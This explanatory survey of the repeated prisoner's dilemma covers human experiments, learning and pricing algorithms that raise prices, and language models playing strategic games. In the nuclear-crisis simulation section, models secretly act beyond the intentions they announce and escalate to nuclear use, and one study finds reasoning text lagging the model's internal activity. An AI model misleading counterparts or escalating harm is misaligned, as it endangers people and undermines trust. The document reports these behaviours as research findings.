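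The same comparison shows how much trust a player needs. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger is the better choice if the other player uses it with probability at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This minimum falls from 1 at δ = 1/2 to 1/2 at the risk-dominance threshold and 1/5 at δ = 3/4.

In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, the risk-dominance threshold was 0.82 when R was 32, 0.61 when it was 40 and 0.39 when it was 48. Cooperation was therefore risk-dominant in three of the five combinations where it could be an equilibrium. Cooperation rose with experience in those three taken together and fell in the other two taken together.

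| Cooperation is | First-round cooperation, games beginning in rounds 1–10 | Games beginning in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 29% | 6% |
| An equilibrium but not risk-dominant | 31% | 22% |
| Risk-dominant | 47% | 71% |

Risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation, which fell between the first and last games in three of the nine sessions in which it was risk-dominant. The amount of trust that cooperation requires predicts behaviour better than whether cooperation is risk-dominant. With δ = 1/2 and R = 48, a player needed to believe that the other would cooperate with probability at least 0.38, and people cooperated in 39% of first rounds. With δ = 3/4, the required probability was 0.27 when R was 40 and 0.16 when R was 48, and people cooperated in 61% and 85% of first rounds, respectively.

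Chance events in earlier games also affected whether people cooperated. In every combination of δ and R, people were more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and in most combinations they were also more likely to if their previous game had been long. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how each subject learned from such experiences and used the estimates to simulate 1,000 further games. In the simulations, cooperation became almost universal in the most favourable combination but stayed at around 40% with δ = 1/2 and R = 48.

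A larger and more recent test gives the threshold itself only partial support. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,847 people online for *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, which put the equilibrium threshold at 0.375 and the risk-dominance threshold at 7/12 (about 0.583). Each person played ten games with δ at 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. If people followed risk dominance strictly, nobody would cooperate at the two lower values and everybody would at the highest.

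After the first three games, people who played one another cooperated in the first round 41% of the time at δ = 0.4, 53% at 0.55 and 77% at 0.85. Cooperation rose by almost the same amount for each 0.1 increase in δ, whether or not that increase crossed the threshold, so a smooth rise fits these three figures as well as a jump would. Cooperation was still declining at the two lower values when the experiment ended, and more practice might have brought it closer to the prediction. Blonski and colleagues also suggest that people recruited online differ from students in university laboratories, who had cooperated less at values of δ below the threshold. If so, earlier results may have fit the prediction closely partly because the participants were students.

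### Which strategies people use

Experimenters can see players' moves but not the strategies behind them, so they usually list a few candidate strategies and estimate what share of people using each would make the observed moves most likely, allowing for some mistakes. Dal Bó and Fréchette did this for experienced players with a list of six strategies. In the combination least favourable to cooperation, an estimated 92% of players used always defect and 8% used tit for tat. In the most favourable, none used always defect and 56% used tit for tat. Together these two strategies accounted for about 80% of the data.

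The share of win-stay, lose-shift never exceeded 2%, although it would have been an equilibrium for both players to use it in three of the six combinations. Its success in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations is therefore a poor guide to what people do in the laboratory.

Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect explain most behaviour in 15 of the 17 treatments covered by the 2018 survey. But such estimates depend on which strategies researchers consider. From the data for a single treatment, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber estimated that 55% of people used tit for tat, while Yves Breitmoser, who considered a different list of strategies, attributed 90% of behaviour to semi-grim. A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. If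 only one player defected, a semi-grim player cooperates with the same probability whichever player it was.

To find out which description was right, Romero and Rosokha asked people for their strategies directly. At Purdue University, 124 students who had passed a test on the instructions played 60 games with δ = 0.95. In the first ten games, they chose their moves one at a time. After that, they wrote rules that set the probability of cooperation, in whole percentages, for the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. These rules allowed more than ten billion strategies.

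Most of the students' strategies involved some randomisation, but about 30% of students wrote exactly tit for tat, grim trigger or always defect, and another 25% wrote something close to one of them. With practice, students moved towards these three. Nobody wrote semi-grim. Yet when Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's list to the moves that these rules produced, semi-grim appeared to be one of the most popular strategies. His method can evidently mistake a mixture of people following different rules for a single kind of player who randomises.

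Having to write a rule may change how people play. When Romero and Rosokha removed the limit of one round of memory in further sessions, students randomised less and wrote more deterministic rules that depended on longer histories. Both methods nevertheless point to the same few simple strategies.

### Playing against programs

In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, the people who faced extortionate programs did not know what their opponent was. Blonski and colleagues told participants what they were playing, which let the researchers separate the effect of a program's behaviour from the effect of knowing that it is a program. Some participants played a program that imitated people. For each game, it picked a person at random from the human sessions and drew on that person's recorded moves in similar situations. Others played a program that had learned to maximise its own payoff by trial and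 error against the imitator.

| Opponent | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Program imitating people | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Program maximising its own payoff | 10% | 8% | 57% |

People cooperated in the first round 11 to 23 percentage points less often against a program designed to play as a person would than against another person. Part of the reason may be that nobody received the program's earnings, so defecting against it cost no one any money, although the instructions did not mention this.

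The payoff-maximising program always opened with cooperation at δ = 0.85 and never did at the two lower values, as risk dominance predicts. People who played it also came closer to that prediction, but at low δ they may have learned that this opponent never cooperates first. At δ = 0.85 they opened with defection 43% of the time, although they had good reason to cooperate. They averaged 87 points to the program's 56, so exploiting the program earned them slightly less than the 90 points each that steady mutual cooperation would have paid.

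In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues at Jaume I University in Spain found a similar willingness to exploit programs. They had people play either other people or a program that played on a person's behalf and acted as a person would. People were as likely to cooperate with the program as with another person in single games, but less likely to in repeated games. Doubt that the program would cooperate cannot fully explain the gap, because some people defected even though they expected their partner to cooperate, and they were more likely to do so when the partner was a program.

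The repeated games had a fixed number of rounds, so the experiment measures willingness to exploit a partner more than it tests any threshold for δ. In *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021) had already reported that cooperation in games of this kind ranged from 60% to 80% with people and from 20% to 40% with a program, although people's expectations of their partner were similar at the start. Culture may also matter. In one comparison, people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated both alike.

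How much people cooperate may also depend on whether they can talk. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated games with δ = 0.8. Most played against GPT-5.2, a language model, and knew that it was an AI system. Without chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds, although cooperation was risk-dominant from δ = 0.65 upward. Chatting once before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

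This is good evidence that conversation increases cooperation with a language model, and weaker evidence that people treat it as well as they treat each other. Among people who chatted before every round, those facing the model played at a different university from those facing each other and had 120 seconds per conversation instead of 40. Anwar and Georgalos also didn't run games between people without chat, so they could not check whether people would have cooperated less with a silent program than with a silent person.

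When people could chat before every round, their most common strategy against another person was tit for tat, at an estimated 40%. Against the model, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, also at an estimated 40%. This difference is hard to establish because people whose partners rarely defect seldom show how they would respond to defection. The conversations are more informative. People almost always kept a promise to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

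Threats this unreliable can still deter defection. With the standard payoffs, suppose a defection has a 1/2 chance of triggering permanent mutual defection and is otherwise overlooked. A single defection then earns an average of 5(1 − δ) + 2δ, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if δ ≥ 2/3. If the punishment were certain, δ ≥ 1/2 would be enough. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.35 to about 0.52, still well below the 0.8 in their experiment.

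## Experiments with learning algorithms and language models

People come to a laboratory with years of experience of dealing with one another, whereas a learning algorithm starts with none. It tries out moves or strategies and keeps those that earn more, often without any description of the game, so experiments with algorithms show which outcomes trial and error can reach. Language models have learned from text that includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so experimenters also have to ask how much of a model's play repeats what others have written.

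### Why selfish learners end up defecting

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of learners in a very long repeated game. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, so T was 2, R was 1, P was 0 and S was −1. Each learner began with a random memory-one strategy. At each step, it compared its current strategy with a slightly altered version and switched if the altered version would earn more against the other learner's current strategy. Of 100,000 pairs, about 6% settled on mutual cooperation, a smaller number took turns cooperating, and the great majority ended in mutual defection.

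Suppose the other player responds only to the learner's last move, and its probability of cooperating is r higher after cooperation than after defection. One extra cooperative move loses the learner 1 point now and gains it an average of 2r points in the next round, so it raises the learner's total only if r is above 1/2. If we draw the other player's two probabilities of cooperating at random between 0 and 1, r exceeds 1/2 for only one opponent in eight. Most learners therefore start by learning to defect. A learner that defects more in every situation also becomes less responsive, which removes any reason the other player had to cooperate.

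When both players always defect, neither can raise its payoff by changing its strategy slightly. McAvoy and colleagues found that two selfish learners that started by always defecting never stopped, however large the benefit of cooperation. Learning can also settle on cooperation, as Usui and Ueda showed for grim trigger, but it does so from few starting points.

### Changing what the other player learns

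McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the selfish learners with a learner that has two aims. It usually accepts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that reduce the gap when their payoffs are far apart.

Suppose again that both players start by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the new learner begins to cooperate sometimes, which raises the total payoff but lowers its own. Because it now earns less than the other player, it comes to favour strategies that cooperate mainly when the other does. In the calculation above, r rises past 1/2, and a selfish opponent now earns more by cooperating. Most pairs of this kind reached nearly full cooperation, even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost.

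The same learner can find more complicated patterns, such as taking turns defecting. In a game with T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, this earns each player an average of 4, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. Two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all, while a pair with one fairness-minded learner usually learned to take turns. The fairness-minded learner does less well in games where one player alone cannot raise the total payoff, because both players can get stuck at an outcome that is fair but poor.

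McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won when players changed their learning rules about as often as their strategies, but it lost when learning rules changed slowly enough for their long-run results to emerge. These simulations make learning easier than it would be in practice, because each learner can calculate exactly what an altered strategy would earn, and the fairness-minded learner must also know the other player's payoff.

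Selfish learners can also reach this result. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule that takes the other player's learning into account. An ordinary learner estimates how changing its strategy would affect its own payoff if the other player's strategy stayed the same. Foerster's rule adds the effect of the change on the other player's next learning step. In the game above, raising r from 0.4 to 0.6 may not increase the learner's payoff immediately, but it moves a selfish opponent towards cooperation, and each extra cooperative move by the opponent adds 2 points to the learner's payoff. Two learners using Foerster's rule usually ended up cooperating, with strategies similar to tit for tat, while two ordinary learners mostly defected.

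The original rule needs a good deal of information about how the other player learns. In 2024, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues reduced this requirement by giving the learner a long record of play, from which it can infer how the other player is adapting. In their explanation of the cooperation, a learner that anticipates adaptation does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it, much as Press and Dyson's extortioner did against an opponent that kept adjusting its strategy. When two learners that anticipate adaptation meet, each tries to extort the other, and the mutual pressure moves both towards cooperation.

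### Pricing algorithms

Firms that use software to set their prices play a similar repeated game. Each would gain by undercutting the other today, but both would earn more if neither did. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated such firms with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of each price's long-run profit, given the prices both firms charged in the previous round. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes chooses at random, less often as it learns. The programs could not communicate and were not programmed to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price.

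Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next several rounds. This looks like a price war in Green and Porter's model, except that a real price cut started it.

Other economists doubt that such programs have learned to punish. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices in simulations like these can result from too little exploration. A program that stops trying new prices early may never learn that undercutting is profitable. To test this, a researcher can fix one program's strategy and let the other keep exploring. The exploring program should learn to undercut unless the fixed one punishes price cuts. Customers overpay under either explanation, but more exploration would lower prices only if the programs have not learned to punish.

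Evidence also comes from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record lists the stations that adopted it, so in a 2020 working paper Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly, for example by reacting faster to a rival's price. Stations might adopt the software when they already expect higher margins, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict each station's adoption.

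Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In markets with two stations, margins rose by about 28% if both had adopted and did not change if only one had. The increase began about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs were slowly learning not to undercut each other. But Assad and colleagues could observe only prices, not whether the software would have punished a price cut, so the data do not settle the dispute about exploration.

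### Telling a language model how likely the game is to end

A language model plays by reading a prompt with the rules and the history of play, then writing its move. Early studies tested models that their developers have since replaced. Elif Akata and colleagues reported in 2023 that in ten-round games, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once. In 2024, Nicoló Fontana and colleagues found that in 100-round games, two of the three models they tested cooperated more than people typically do.

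In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the discount factor. They used the standard payoffs and told each model the probability that the game would end after any round. No game lasted more than 30 rounds. The population of 24 players started with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten fixed strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger and a player that moved at random. In each of five phases, every player played all the others, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The table gives the models' cooperation rates.

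| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium from δ = 1/2 and is risk-dominant from δ = 3/5. Both values lie between the second and third rows. Gemini's behaviour fits the theory, since it mostly cooperated in the two longer games and almost never in the shortest. GPT-4o mini's cooperation changed in the opposite direction. Explaining one move in the short games, it mentioned the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated to build trust. By the third phase it had disappeared from the population, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

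The experiment included only one value of δ below the thresholds, so it cannot show where Gemini would switch. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, and GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions in the shortest games before it died out. The direction of the difference is clear, but the exact rates could easily change in a second run.

In a separate tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played each other, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. The chance of ending was 10%. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of rounds, but they differed in how often they cooperated after the other player had exploited them or after both had defected. These two rates determine how well a permanent defector would do. Suppose a model cooperates first, then with probability x after being exploited and z after mutual defection.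 The discounted share q of rounds in which it cooperates with a permanent defector satisfies

q = (1 − δ) + δ[xq + z(1 − q)],

and the defector averages 1 + 4q.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited (x) | Cooperates after mutual defection (z) | Permanent defector's average at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 15.1% | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3% | 16.3% | 2.37 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6% | 39.7% | 3.30 |

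A player who always defects would therefore earn less than the 3 from cooperation against Gemini or GPT-4o mini, but more against Claude. Claude still did better than GPT-4o mini in this tournament, where it met no permanent defector. The calculation is rough because the rates are averages over different opponents, and a model might respond differently to a player who never cooperates.

### Ten rounds with an announced end

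*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The basic version had the standard payoffs and neutral letters for the two moves, and the models were told that they would play ten rounds. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another and against fixed strategies. The other nine, which included the developers' stronger models, played only against fixed strategies and only once in each condition.

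Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across versions, it fell in OpenAI's Mini series, from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash series, from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. Defection rose from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini. This is less than double, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a firm upgrading from one to the other would find that the new model defects 33 times as often. Not all of OpenAI's newer models became uncooperative, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

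Because the models knew which round was last, backward induction predicts defection throughout. Three models illustrate how differently they behaved.

| Model | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates in round 10 | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 2.7% | Under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

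Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9 but never in round 10. This is close to the equilibria that Kreps and colleagues described in 1982, in which players cooperate until near the end to preserve a reputation for reciprocity. GPT-5 Nano came closest to the backward induction prediction, but it hardly responded to what the other player did.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, because they went on cooperating when nobody could punish them for defecting. The last two columns fit a simpler description, in which Claude kept reciprocating as if the last round were like any other. If 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, a player with Claude's usual response rates would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10. A figure like 59% is quite possible, because some of the opponents were programs that always defected or moved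 at random. Claude could have kept reciprocating because it values cooperation or because it does not reason backwards from the end, and Affonso accepts that the experiment cannot rule out the second explanation.

The mix of opponents also affects the comparison between models. A player that copies its opponent's moves cooperates less when more of its opponents defect, and the nine models that faced only fixed strategies met a different mix from the other sixteen. This may explain some of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models and its stronger ones. The difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano is better supported, because it remains when we count only rounds that followed cooperation by the other player. The results also call for caution because the paper's trial counts don't agree. It reports 51,906 trials in total, but 54,560 in one part of the design and about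 3,300 in the other.

### Comparison with human players

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) tested whether five small models that anyone can download behave like people. Each model played 100 rounds with T = 4 and the other payoffs standard. The prompt used blue and yellow as names for the moves and mentioned many rounds without giving the number. In one setting, two copies of a model played each other and both saw the history. In the other, one player was told that its opponent would change from round to round, and it faced a copy with no memory.

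The human comparison figures come from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% with changing partners, as one would expect if they cooperate partly to influence what their partner does next. The models showed little sign of cooperating for this reason.

| Player | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
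| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed. The results for fixed partners are weak evidence about strategy, because when Qwen and its copy both always cooperate, Qwen might be using tit for tat, using grim trigger or cooperating unconditionally. The setting with changing partners is more informative, because a player who reciprocates to protect a relationship has no reason to do so with a stranger.

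The study is small, and each figure appears to come from a single 100-round game. The change of partners existed only in the prompt. The prompt also described the model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have discouraged calculation. The results are reasonable evidence that these models are poor stand-ins for human subjects, but they do not show how larger models play.

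### Following the reasoning sentence by sentence

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined whether this helps. They tested one open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with the standard payoffs. In each round, they showed the model the last ten rounds of play and told it there was a 70% chance of another round. The model did not know that every game lasted 30 rounds. It played 50 games against each of five fixed opponents.

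Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and measured the probability it then assigned to each move and to each possible type of opponent. This let them compare the model's choice before any reasoning with its choice at the end.

| Opponent | Probability of best move before reasoning | Probability of best move after reasoning | Correct identification after reasoning |
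|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.27 | 0.83 | 88% |
| Always defect | 0.34 | 0.94 | 96% |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.87 | 26% |
| Grim trigger | 0.41 | 0.88 | 21% |
| Tit for tat | 0.71 | 0.35 | 51% |

Reasoning helped against four of the opponents and hurt against tit for tat. The high score against grim trigger is less impressive than it looks, because the model often defected early, and after that defecting is the best reply. Defecting is also the best reply to a random player, whether or not the model knows who it faces. Tit for tat is the only opponent with which the model could have restored mutual cooperation by cooperating again.

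At δ = 0.7, the model should always cooperate with tit for tat. If both cooperated in the last round, continuing to cooperate averages 3, while alternating between defection and cooperation averages 2.94. If the model has just defected, cooperating again averages 2.1, while defecting forever averages 1. But after a run of mutual defection, tit for tat looks the same as a player who always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model finished with the wrong answer about tit for tat, its reasoning had contained the right answer earlier. In one example, the model considered tit for tat, then turned to the possibility that the opponent was punishing or exploiting it.

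The model could have tested, at a small loss of payoff, whether its opponent was playing tit for tat. Suppose the only possibilities are tit for tat and a permanent defector, and both players have just defected. The model can cooperate once, then defect and check whether the opponent cooperates in that second round. If the opponent does, the model returns to steady cooperation. This plan averages 2.08 against tit for tat and 0.7 against a permanent defector, compared with 1 from never testing, so it is worth trying if the chance of tit for tat is above about 22%. In the last ten rounds, the model gave tit for tat an average probability of 0.43, though this varied widely between games. It gave defection an average probability of 0.73.

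The written reasoning seems to have influenced the moves. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues removed important sentences, the probabilities in later sentences changed. The model's assessment of its opponent usually stabilized before its choice of move. But the text was not a complete record. In one game, a method for reading the model's internal activity detected words related to exploitation about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before any appeared in the written reasoning.

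### Equilibrium reasoning or recall

Nearly all these experiments use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear throughout the literature the models were trained on. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall of this literature cannot explain their results, because no published source gives the right move against another language model in a game that may end at any time. The models also wrote a short explanation of every move. In a sample of these explanations, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in about 95% and the OpenAI models in about 76%.

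This makes it unlikely that the models were repeating a memorised sequence of moves. They could still have been recalling the textbook advice to defect when the game will probably end soon. A better test would keep δ and the wording the same and change the payoffs so that cooperation stops being an equilibrium. At δ = 0.4, for example, grim trigger can support cooperation if T is 4, where the threshold for δ is 1/3, but not if T is 5, where it is 1/2. Remembering that short games favour defection gives a player no reason to treat these games differently, but working out the equilibria does.

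Games against fixed strategies also do not require equilibrium reasoning, because the model only has to find a good reply to an opponent whose strategy does not change. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied had some difficulty even with this. It mentioned tit for tat by name in its reasoning, so it had evidently learned about the strategy, but it still did not choose the right move.

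Evidence about the effect of wording is limited. Affonso planned versions of the games with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them on a large scale. Gao and Raffo used colours as labels but did not run a matching test with the usual names. In 2023, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari made a more direct comparison using single-round games, in which they put the same payoffs into different settings, such as business or friendship. They found that GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting, while GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

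### Threats and bargaining

A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may still bargain hard. Affonso also tested models on a game in which two players each demand a share of a sum and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. When models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51%, and those that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less. Many demands were cautious. Two players who each ask for 40% get what they asked for but leave a fifth of the sum unclaimed. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, close to what people offer.

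Neither of these games lets a player threaten to harm the other, but the simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. On every turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

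Threats rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at or above the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear-level actions included alerts and warnings as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

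These percentages don't show whether nuclear threats helped, because the experiment did not measure how often opponents would have de-escalated without them. Threats would have had some effect if that rate were 10%, but would have made matters worse if it were 40%. Payne found that the few successful threats came from players who had already shown that they would act.

Giving the models a deadline made a large difference. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline and nine did not, though those nine stopped after 40 turns at most.

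| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and kept to it. Its opponents escalated because they expected no strong response. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack shortly before the deadline, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because of GPT-5.2's record. As with Gemini 3 Pro's defections in round 10, good behaviour earlier in the game was a poor guide to what a model would do when little time remained for retaliation. However, the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of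 the two.

Claude was more consistent about when it misled its opponents. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle level, where nuclear use becomes an option, it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. A player that believes a threat will still not give in if it expects to lose more by yielding.

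The instructions encouraged that expectation. Some scenarios included warnings that backing down would cause other allies to defect, or that the opportunity might not come again. The prompts also gave the leaders personalities, one of which was unpredictable. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a player had little to gain by conceding. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players can earn more by returning to cooperation, so even a selfish player has a reason to accept a settlement.

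## How threats divide the gains

Two players who would both gain from an agreement can still disagree about its terms. With the standard payoffs and patient players, an equal split is stable, but so are many unequal ones, and the folk theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. Bargaining theorists try to predict which split the players will agree on. Their predictions usually depend on how each player would fare without an agreement, which a player can sometimes change with a threat.

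### Withdrawing cooperation and inflicting harm

A player can threaten to withdraw cooperation, as when a country ends a trade agreement, or to inflict harm at its own expense, as when a country pays for ships to blockade its neighbour's ports. The plain prisoner's dilemma contains only the first kind of threat. Defecting is the worst thing one player can do to the other, but it also earns the defector the most in the current round, so carrying out the threat involves no immediate sacrifice.

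To add the second kind, suppose player A has a third action, harming, which lowers A's payoff by 1 point and B's by 4 points compared with defecting. A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A harms** | 4, −4 | 0, −3 |

In a single round, A would never harm B, because defecting earns A 1 point more whatever B does. But the option to harm lowers B's minmax payoff from 1 to −3, while A's stays at 1. If both are patient enough, A can now exploit B in every round, earning 5 while B earns 0, because B would get less by refusing. The option to harm therefore makes more outcomes stable, including worse ones for B, but it doesn't determine which one occurs.

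### Nash's theory of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed a way to select one. He considered two people who can discuss their situation and make an enforceable agreement. First, each independently commits to a threat. The payoffs they would get if both carried out their threats are the threat point, (d₁, d₂). They then agree on the feasible payoffs u₁ and u₂ that make the product

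(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950), an earlier version of the paper, already describes two ways to justify a solution. One starts from axioms, general properties that a reasonable solution should have, and shows that only one solution has them all. The other models the negotiation. Each player names a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, both carry out their threats. Any two demands that exactly use up the available total are in equilibrium, so this model alone predicts very little. Nash therefore made the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. A player who asks for a little more then risks losing everything above the threat point, and the player with more to lose is more cautious. If the players can transfer payoffs freely, they are equally cautious only when both have the same amount to lose.

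In that case the product is largest when both gain equally over the threat point. If the total is 6, A receives

(6 + d_A − d_B)/2,

and B receives the rest. A therefore wants the difference d_A − d_B to be as large as possible, and B wants it to be as small as possible. If both threaten to defect, the difference is 0. If A threatens to harm instead, A's own threat payoff falls by 1 but B's falls by 4, so the difference rises to 3. B's best threat is still to defect, since cooperating with a player who harms would raise the difference to 8.

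| A's threat | Threat point | Joint gain from agreeing | Division of the 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 4 | 3, 3 |
| Harm | 0, −3 | 9 | 4.5, 1.5 |

The threat moves 1.5 points a round from B to A, although A never carries it out. It works because carrying it out would hurt B more than A. If harming B lowered A's payoff by 5 points instead of 1, A would do better to threaten only defection.

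The example assumes that B can pay A directly. If they can only agree on a pattern of moves, A's advantage is smaller. Maximising the product then gives A 3.5 and B 2.25, which they can reach if both cooperate in three rounds out of four and A defects while B cooperates in the fourth. The total falls to 5.75 because their combined payoff is lower when A defects on B than when both cooperate.

Nash also proved that the choice of threats always leads to a single pair of final payoffs. Every agreement is efficient, so a threat that raises one player's final payoff lowers the other's. This makes the choice of threats purely competitive, even though both players want to reach an agreement.

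The theory's weak point is its assumption that threats bind. Suppose B rejects the offer of 1.5. A must now harm B and earn 0, although defecting would earn 1. If B expects A to reconsider, the threat point returns to (1, 1) and each player again gets 3. A court might enforce the players' agreement, but few courts would enforce a promise to harm someone. Repetition can give A a reason to carry out a punishment that lowers its own payoff, but it also allows many other equilibria, so Nash's theory no longer gives a single prediction.

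### A reputation for stubbornness

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling took what he called a tactical approach to both open negotiation and tacit bargaining between adversaries. According to *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), theorists have since formalised his idea that bargainers try to commit themselves to favourable positions. One approach is to assume that a few bargainers really are committed and work out what everyone else will do.

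*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) applies this approach to repeated games. In each round, the players choose actions in the stage game and make demands. Either can accept the other's terms at any moment, which creates an enforceable contract for the rest of the game. Until then, each receives the payoffs from their current actions. If both players are certain to be rational, a folk theorem still applies, and almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium.

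Abreu and Pearce then add a small probability that each player is stubborn. A stubborn player announces at the start a demand and the action they will take until the other player accepts the demand, and never gives way. A normal player can make the same announcement and back down later.

A normal player gains by imitating a stubborn one because the other player cannot tell the difference. If A has revealed that it is normal, while B may still be stubborn, B can keep insisting on its terms, and Abreu and Pearce prove that A accepts them at once. Revealing oneself as normal therefore amounts to giving in, so each normal player picks a stubborn player's position to imitate and hopes that the other gives in first.

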